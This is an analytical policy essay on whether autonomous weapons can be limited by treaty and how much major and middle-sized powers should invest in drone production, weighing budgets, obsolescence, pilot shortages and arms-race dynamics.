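In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) connects the dispute to the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". The definition matters because, according to the *Washington Post*, American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets in the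 first day of the war with Iran. If people made the decisions to strike, that use would not have broken Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons.

In response, Trump ordered agencies in June to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026). By September the Pentagon was preparing to move its classified AI work to other suppliers.

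Limits set by AI companies would have little effect on cheap drones, because their guidance relies on small, open-source vision models rather than large language models like Claude. Anyone can download and retrain the vision models, so no company can take them away from an army that misuses them.

### Does military need make limits impossible?

Armies have strong reasons to want autonomous drones. Jamming cuts the pilot's link, and a single FPV strike typically takes three to six people, according to Bondar and Mande. An army that gave up autonomous search would need more crews and might be unable to use drones where its enemy still could. If neither side could check the other's software, each would have reason to suspect cheating.

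But armies don't need full autonomy for every mission. Terminal guidance and fibre-optic cables already overcome much of the jamming while a person chooses the target. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything by itself, although Russia's V2U has come closest. Later in the same paper, they say that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, so their evidence for an urgent race is less clear than their conclusion. Commanders also have a reason to want control, since a drone that mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one could attack its own side.

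Two earlier agreements suggest that military need determines which limits last. In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States, Russia and China all joined, and no army is known to have used such lasers on a large scale. The ban was easy to accept because armies could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

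The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty went much further and banned the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Its supporters could not get a complete ban through the CCW, so they negotiated the treaty outside it. More than 160 states joined, and most of the countries that had made these mines stopped making them, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty because they felt threatened by Russia.

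Løvold wants supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty to negotiate it outside the CCW, as supporters of the mine treaty did. The mine treaty shows that a treaty made this way can change what many countries do but may not bind the countries most likely to fight a large war.

### Could partial limits hold?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposes two narrower rules, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and allow others to attack only "military objectives by nature". That category includes tanks and warships but not a civilian ferry carrying troops, which becomes a military target only because of how an army uses it.

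Software can tell people from tanks more easily than soldiers from civilians, so the ban on targeting people is technically realistic. Investigators who recovered readable software could also check whether it was trained to recognise people. But Russia attacks mainly with small groups of infantry, so the ban would rule out many of the targets Ukraine most wants to hit. The second rule would cause a similar problem for Taiwan, because China plans to carry troops on ferries. In both cases a pilot could still attack, but only if the link to the drone worked.

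Limits on area and duration would reduce drones' military usefulness less. A limit somewhat above an FPV drone's usual range and flight time would hardly affect it. Such limits matter more for long-range drones, which could search a whole city. An area limit works only if the drone can determine its position, which jamming of satellite navigation can prevent. A timer would still work, and so would a rule that a drone must crash without attacking if it gets lost. But under that rule, Russia would have to accept that its enemy could defeat its drones by disrupting their navigation.

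Armies are therefore most likely to keep limits that barely weaken them, such as time limits on small drones, or that they want anyway, such as protection against hitting their own vehicles. A ban on using autonomous weapons against people would do more good but would be harder to keep during a desperate war.

### Little effect on production

The main proposals in Geneva are unlikely to slow competition in drone manufacturing. The mine treaty cut production because its members gave up making and owning mines, and none of these proposals would require the same for drones. A factory could comply by installing different software on the same airframe. Requiring a person to choose each target could increase the number of drones an army needs, because more of them would lose contact before the pilot marked a target.

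The United States is expanding its autonomous weapons programs while the talks continue. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and its budget request for 2027 is roughly $54 billion, according to CSIS. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by October 2027, as Vincent reported, about a year before the Geneva text is due. If that text affects drones, it will probably limit what their software may attack, and manufacturers will still want to make as many as they can sell.

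## Should major powers invest heavily in drone production?

No treaty is likely to limit drone production soon, so each government has to decide how much to spend on it. There is a strong case for building up factories, parts suppliers and trained crews before a war, because all three take months or years to create. Stockpiling finished drones is harder to justify, since many would be out of date before anyone used them. The right amount to spend depends on where a country expects to fight and on whether it or its enemy would choose when the war starts.

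### The case for spending heavily

Advocates of heavy spending point to how fast wars use up weapons. In spring 2026 American forces fired Patriot interceptors more than ten times as fast as Lockheed Martin could make them. Anti-ship missiles are also slow to replace. Horowitz and Kahn write that Lockheed hopes to be able to make about 500 of its best anti-ship missiles a year, but only after several years of investment in new production lines. They think the United States could scale up production of a drone like LUCAS within months, as Russia did with its version of the Shahed.

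In August, Horowitz and four colleagues at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, developed the argument in *Out of Ammo* (Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues, 2026). They argue that no reform could produce enough submarines, fighters and advanced missiles within two years to defeat a Chinese attack on Taiwan. They recommend continuing to buy those weapons but also ordering cheap drones, sensors and missiles immediately, putting speed ahead of cost and quality. They accept that some investments will fail and that haste could lead to waste and fraud.

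They propose splitting a large order for LUCAS among several manufacturers, as the United States did with cargo ships in the Second World War. They give LUCAS a range of about 2,000 kilometres and a payload of at least 50 kilograms, close to the Shahed's, but CSIS puts the figures at roughly 800 kilometres and 18 kilograms. If CSIS is right, the drone has less than half the range they assume and would do little damage to a ship.

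Eric Schmidt bases his case for heavy investment on what he has seen in Ukraine, where he says a unit's power now depends on how many skilled drone operators it has and whether it can use drones in large numbers. Erik Davis, a US Army special operations colonel, bases his on price in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*. An army can buy more than 130 FPV drones for the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile, so it would get 13 hits even if only one drone in ten hit its target. Someone has to fly all 130 missions, though, which is why Schmidt counts operators as well as drones.

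The time needed to set up a factory depends on what it makes. Russia was assembling Shaheds about a year after Iran's first deliveries, but Ukrainian companies needed two or three years to make their own motors and flight controllers. Feldmann and Keselman (2025), in *Factories First*, think an American motor factory using only domestic parts could be ready in 12 months and make motors for about $30 each. They expect more trouble with circuit boards, because the American share of world production has fallen from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent. A government that waited for a war to invest could probably assemble drones within a year but might have no battery cells or magnets to put in them, so early investment matters most for parts.

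Feldmann, a manufacturing entrepreneur, and Keselman, a lecturer at MIT, want Congress to commit $25 billion to $30 billion over five years. They think output could reach a million drones a year within 12 months, 10 million in the third year and 100 million in the fifth. Their budget is too small for that output. Production in those three years alone would total 111 million drones, so $30 billion would pay at most $270 for each, while the Pentagon's 2026 prices start at $3,500. At the Army's target of $2,000, the money would buy 15 million drones, which would still be enough to start an industry.

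### How much the United States spends

In March 2026 Horowitz and Kahn estimated that the United States spends less than 0.5 per cent of its defence budget on fielding precise mass. They don't show their calculation, but the 2027 budget figures allow a rough check.

| 2027 figure | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Requested to buy uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion | 1.1% of $1.5 trillion |
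| Requested for all uncrewed efforts | $53.6 billion | 3.6% of $1.5 trillion |
| The same, plus related munitions, defences and aircraft | $74.6 billion | 5.0% of $1.5 trillion |
| Senate bill, for drones and defences against them | $6.2 billion | 0.6% of $1.07 trillion |

The request comes from DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), and the last row comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Task & Purpose reports that the $53.6 billion covers training and maintenance as well as buying drones. According to Oliverio's breakdown, $14.4 billion of it is for defences against drones and $13.5 billion is for supplying forces under attack.

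Congress is unlikely to approve the whole request, so the Senate bill is the better guide. The $1.5 trillion includes $350 billion that the administration wanted through reconciliation, and Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). About $2 billion of the Senate bill's $6.2 billion is for a task force that defends against drones, and the remaining $4.2 billion is 0.4 per cent of the bill's total. The share could be somewhat higher, because the services may also pay for drones from other accounts. The bill also provides $47.2 billion for munitions, most of it for nine types of missile.

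Horowitz and Kahn's figure therefore looks about right for 2027 too, unless Congress approves much more than the Senate committee proposed. But a lack of money was only part of the problem in 2026. The Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan* set aside about $16 billion to put low-cost weapons into production. Doshi and colleagues count at least $7.7 billion specifically for precise mass and found in August that the Pentagon had spent less than 10 per cent of it. Signing contracts to spend that money would do more in the short term than a larger budget.

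### Lanchester's square law

Supporters of mass production often appeal to Lanchester's square law, which gives numbers more weight than quality. Suppose that 1,000 ordinary tanks fight 500 tanks that are four times as good, and that every tank can fire at every enemy tank. Multiplying each side's quality by the square of its numbers gives:

1 × 1,000² = 1,000,000

4 × 500² = 1,000,000

The two sides are evenly matched, so having twice as many tanks offsets a fourfold advantage in quality. Numbers count twice because the larger side fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy. If all the tanks were equally good, the side with 1,000 would destroy all 500 enemy tanks and still have:

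√(1,000² − 500²) ≈ 866 tanks

It would lose only 134. But the law doesn't hold if some of the tanks can't fire. On a narrow road where only the leading tanks can see each other, the rest wait to replace losses, so having twice as many tanks offsets only a twofold advantage in quality.

Davis explains why the square law, under which doubling production would quadruple a country's strength, often doesn't apply to drones. Unlike a gun, a one-way drone attacks only once, and the enemy may shoot it down before it arrives. Attack drones also rarely fight each other, so adding more doesn't protect the rest the way extra tanks do.

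Against an undefended target, 1,000 drones that hit 20 per cent of the time achieve 200 hits, the same as 500 drones that hit 40 per cent of the time. Doubling the number of drones therefore offsets only a twofold advantage in quality, which makes better guidance more valuable than the square law implies. Numbers matter more when an attacker sends more drones than the defender can stop, as in the salvo model. But that depends on how many drones arrive at one place in a short time, so launchers and crews matter as well as total production.

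Davis still uses Lanchester's law for the moment when troops seize a position. An attacker gains from concentrating its soldiers once it has suppressed the enemy's drones. Until then it has to spread them out, because a large group attracts drones. His analysis gives good reason to buy drones, but no reason to think that a side with twice as many drones is four times as strong.

### A million drones in storage

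Suppose a country buys a million drones and uses none of them in peacetime. A third become obsolete each year, and the country replaces them at the same price. The table leaves out storage and training costs.

| Price per drone | First purchase | Value lost each year | Total after five yearly replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2 billion | $667 million | $5.3 billion |
| $5,000 | $5 billion | $1.67 billion | $13.3 billion |

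The United States could easily afford a million drones. Even at $5 billion, they would cost less than 0.5 per cent of the Senate's defence bill. But they would last only about 40 days if used at the rate Ukraine plans to buy them in 2026. Even if the United States bought a million every year, its stock could never exceed 3 million, because at that size as many drones would become obsolete each year as it bought.

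Colonel Dustin Thomas, whose unit manages the Pentagon's Blue List of approved drones, gives a smaller example in Breaking Defense's *In the rush to buy drones, make sure not to stockpile obsolescence* (2026). The Pentagon buys 100,000 drones at $1,000 each, and the enemy finds a countermeasure after American forces have used 30,000. The price of each useful drone is then:

$100 million ÷ 30,000 ≈ $3,300

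Thomas would rather store parts and pay for factories that can switch designs quickly. His argument is sound for a large stock, but obsolescence doesn't always make the whole drone useless. If only the guidance module is out of date, replacing 333,000 modules at $300 each would cost $100 million, compared with $667 million for new drones at $2,000 each. This works only if the army has chosen a drone with parts that are easy to swap.

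The enemy in Thomas's example also adapts only after facing the drones in combat. Davis writes that Russia and Ukraine often adapt to each other's jamming and drones in less than 12 weeks. An army that would use up its stock within about three months could therefore use much of it before the enemy adapted. CSIS's *Industrial Athleticism* similarly recommends making enough simple drones for the first months of a war and then spending on factories, software and testing. Drones can still become outdated in peacetime if armies elsewhere find ways to stop them, as they did with ordinary radio-controlled FPV drones in Ukraine.

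### Pilots may run out before drones do

In September 2026 the US Army had about 10,000 small attack drones and expected another 30,000, but its squads lacked qualified pilots. The Jerusalem Post's *Factories can now build drones faster than armies can learn* attributes this warning to Colonel Gregory Merkl, who directs the Army's part of Drone Dominance. Rubi Liani of the drone maker XTEND, who wrote the article, proposes software that lets one person command many drones. His company sells such software, but Merkl's warning is good evidence of a pilot shortage.

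A rough calculation shows how many people a large stock would need. If an army used a million drones in 90 days and each crew launched five a day, it would need:

1,000,000 ÷ (90 × 5) ≈ 2,200 crews

An FPV strike takes three to six people, so the crews alone would require between 6,700 and 13,300 soldiers, before counting casualties, rest or the people who find targets and repair drones. A large army could find that many, but it would have to train them before the war. Terminal guidance helps because soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less. The shortage of trained crews is therefore a good reason to spend part of any drone budget on training and software, but not to put off building factories.

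Armies also need command systems to direct pilots and keep drones from attacking their own side. On 29 June 2026 Hegseth created a single office to oversee nearly all of the Pentagon's work on drones, according to Doshi and colleagues. The office can set common technical standards, which would make it easier for drones from different companies to work together.

### What else the money could buy

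Bronk argues in Foreign Affairs that drones could take money from the aircraft and ships on which America's lead over China depends. This objection gets stronger as the drone budget grows. The Senate bill has $42 billion for shipbuilding and $11.1 billion to buy and maintain F-35 fighters. A $5 billion drone purchase would be small by comparison, but the administration's $53.6 billion for uncrewed efforts is more than the shipbuilding budget. The Hoover Institution recommends combining large numbers of drones with ordinary troops, logistics and other weapons, which is sensible but doesn't show how to divide the money.

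Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, argues in *How to Lose the Drone War* that more money, more factories and faster purchasing will not be enough for the United States. American forces bought expensive, remotely operated drones because they expected to win short wars from a distance with few casualties. If future wars are longer and bloodier, leaders need a new theory of victory before they buy, meaning an explanation of how drones would help to achieve the war's aims. They also need to resist the military services' habit of asking for bigger and more expensive models. One small Army drone then in development was to cost between $70,000 and $170,000.

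Doshi and colleagues do have a theory of victory, which is to destroy Chinese ships and aircraft to stop China from taking Taiwan. This plan mainly requires long-range drones, cheap anti-ship missiles and sensors. The Pentagon's current Drone Dominance programme buys only short-range drones, which are poorly suited to that plan, so Schneider's objection applies more to the programme than to Horowitz's proposals. American soldiers could still use short-range drones in a land war in Europe, but a government should decide which war it is preparing for before it orders them in large numbers.

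### Defences could improve

Heavy investment would be a mistake if a cheap new defence made attack drones useless. Feldmann and Keselman try to rule out lasers as such a defence. They calculate that a defender would need about 278 one-megawatt lasers, each destroying one drone a second, to protect a 10-kilometre front against a million drones. That many lasers would destroy a million drones in an hour, so they are assuming that the whole swarm arrives within an hour. If it took ten hours, 28 lasers would be enough. No army has launched close to a million drones in a day, let alone at one place.

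Davis argues more convincingly that lasers have been "a couple years away" for more than a decade. They need so much power that they are currently practical only at fixed sites and on large ships.

Ukraine's success with interceptors is the best evidence that defences can catch up, but interceptors are also cheap drones, and Ukraine needs them in large numbers. Better interceptors change which drones a country should make but don't reduce its need for factories. A cheap laser that worked in any weather would reduce that need, which is another reason to prefer factories that can make other products over stockpiles of one type of drone.

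### When rivals build too

Davis compares military competition to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Suppose two rivals have a million drones each. If one doubles its stock, it gains an advantage, so the other doubles too. At $2,000 a drone, this costs each side $2 billion and leaves the balance unchanged, but a war would be more destructive. Neither can safely stop alone, though both would be better off if they had agreed not to start.

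This reasoning applies best to long-range attack drones, which threaten an opponent's cities and bases, and less to drones that are mainly useful for defence. Interceptors can't attack a city, and an FPV drone on a Taiwanese beach can't reach the Chinese mainland. If Taiwan bought more of both, an invasion would be harder, but China would be no less safe at home.

Drones become obsolete quickly, so a government has less reason to panic about a rival's large stock. But a leader who already wants a war has a reason to start it while the drones are new.

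Exaggerated estimates of a rival's capacity can also fuel an arms race. Feldmann and Keselman calculate that Chinese civilian factories could switch to armed drones in less than a year and make a billion annually, using under 5 per cent of China's battery output. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate is 500,000 a month, or 6 million a year, less than one-hundredth as many. The higher figure describes what China's supply of parts might allow, but it is a poor guide to the threat because China would have to launch 2.7 million drones a day to use a year's output.

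A country can also deter an attack without matching its rival's output. The Washington Examiner's *America should work fast and establish drone dominance* argues that the United States doesn't need as many drones as Russia, only enough industrial capacity to convince an enemy that it can't win by outproducing America. Building that capacity costs much less than building a matching stockpile and gives rivals less reason to respond.

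### Four ways to prepare

Governments can combine the policies below. The costs of the first two follow from prices of $2,000 to $5,000 a drone.

| Policy | Cost | How soon it provides drones | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile a million finished drones | $2–5 billion, then $0.7–1.7 billion a year | Immediately | The drones become obsolete |
| Keep factories running on orders of 100,000 a year | $200–500 million a year | Some immediately, large numbers within months | Parts run out when production rises |
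| Subsidise civilian industry and parts | Billions of dollars over several years | Years | Companies fail when the subsidy ends |
| Buy from or build with allies | Often the lowest price per drone | Weeks to months for an existing design | The ally keeps its output in a war |

The first two policies work well together. A stock of 300,000 drones that loses a third of its value each year needs 100,000 replacements a year, enough to keep a production line open. At $5,000 a drone, the stock would cost $1.5 billion at first and $500 million a year afterwards. Soldiers could still train with the outdated drones. Each year's order could be for a newer design. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, a Pentagon budget official, told DefenseScoop that this is why it makes sense to fund much of the new drone work as research and development, rather than choosing one model and buying it "forever".

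The US Army has also begun to make drones itself. *Army's big drone ambition runs into the hard part* (Judson, 2025) describes SkyFoundry, a plan to turn depots and arsenals that once made tank parts and artillery shells into a network of drone factories. Nadia Schadlow, of the Hudson Institute, argues that the government should promise to buy from private companies instead of building a parallel industry. A state factory can stay open between orders when a private one might go bankrupt. But private companies make most of Ukraine's FPV drones, which supports Schadlow's approach. State factories may be more useful for explosives and other parts with no civilian market.

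The case for subsidies is strongest for parts, because Chinese export restrictions severely strained even Ukraine's large drone industry, according to RUSI. Doshi and colleagues report that the Pentagon has $1.4 billion available to expand the American drone industry. Much of it should probably go to battery cells, magnets and circuit boards, which take longest to replace and have civilian buyers who could keep the factories open in peacetime. Feldmann and Keselman also want carmakers' suppliers to make cameras and metal parts for drones. These companies already make such parts by the million but won't set up production lines for drones without guaranteed orders.

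Allies could provide drone designs sooner than subsidies could produce them. The Washington Examiner article recommends that the United States learn from Ukraine's designs and production methods while investing in its own manufacturers. Feldmann and Keselman suggest that allies later copy American production lines, which would make the industry harder to destroy.

### Who should invest heavily?

The United States has good reason to spend several billion dollars a year on drone production, mainly on parts, long-range drones and interceptors. China would probably choose when to attack Taiwan, so the United States can't wait for signs of war before it builds factories. Heavier spending would be right if the United States expected a war within two years, or one that would outlast its missile stocks, and if it had enough trained crews and drones that could reach the fighting. The Pentagon's full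 $53.6 billion request is harder to justify while it is still struggling to spend the money it has.

China has less reason to stockpile simple drones years ahead, because it has the factories to make them quickly and could start shortly before a war of its choosing. The drones would be new when the war began, though a sudden rise in production might warn its enemies. China would gain more from investing in what civilian companies don't already provide, such as warheads, crews and guidance that can withstand jamming. Investing heavily in production itself would make sense if China expected a long war in which missiles could reach its coastal factories.

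How much a middle-sized state should invest in drones depends most on its geography. If it has a hostile neighbour and too little artillery, a large drone force could be one of the cheapest ways to hold its border. For a state with a defence budget of $20 billion, buying 100,000 drones at $2,000 each would take 1 per cent of one year's spending, and replacing a third of them each year would cost $67 million annually. A state with open borders to its allies could keep enough drones for the first weeks of a war and share a factory with those allies. An island vulnerable to blockade would need a much larger stock, even though more of it would go to waste. A state far from any likely enemy would do better to train some pilots, buy a few thousand drones for practice and sign an agreement with an ally that could supply the rest.
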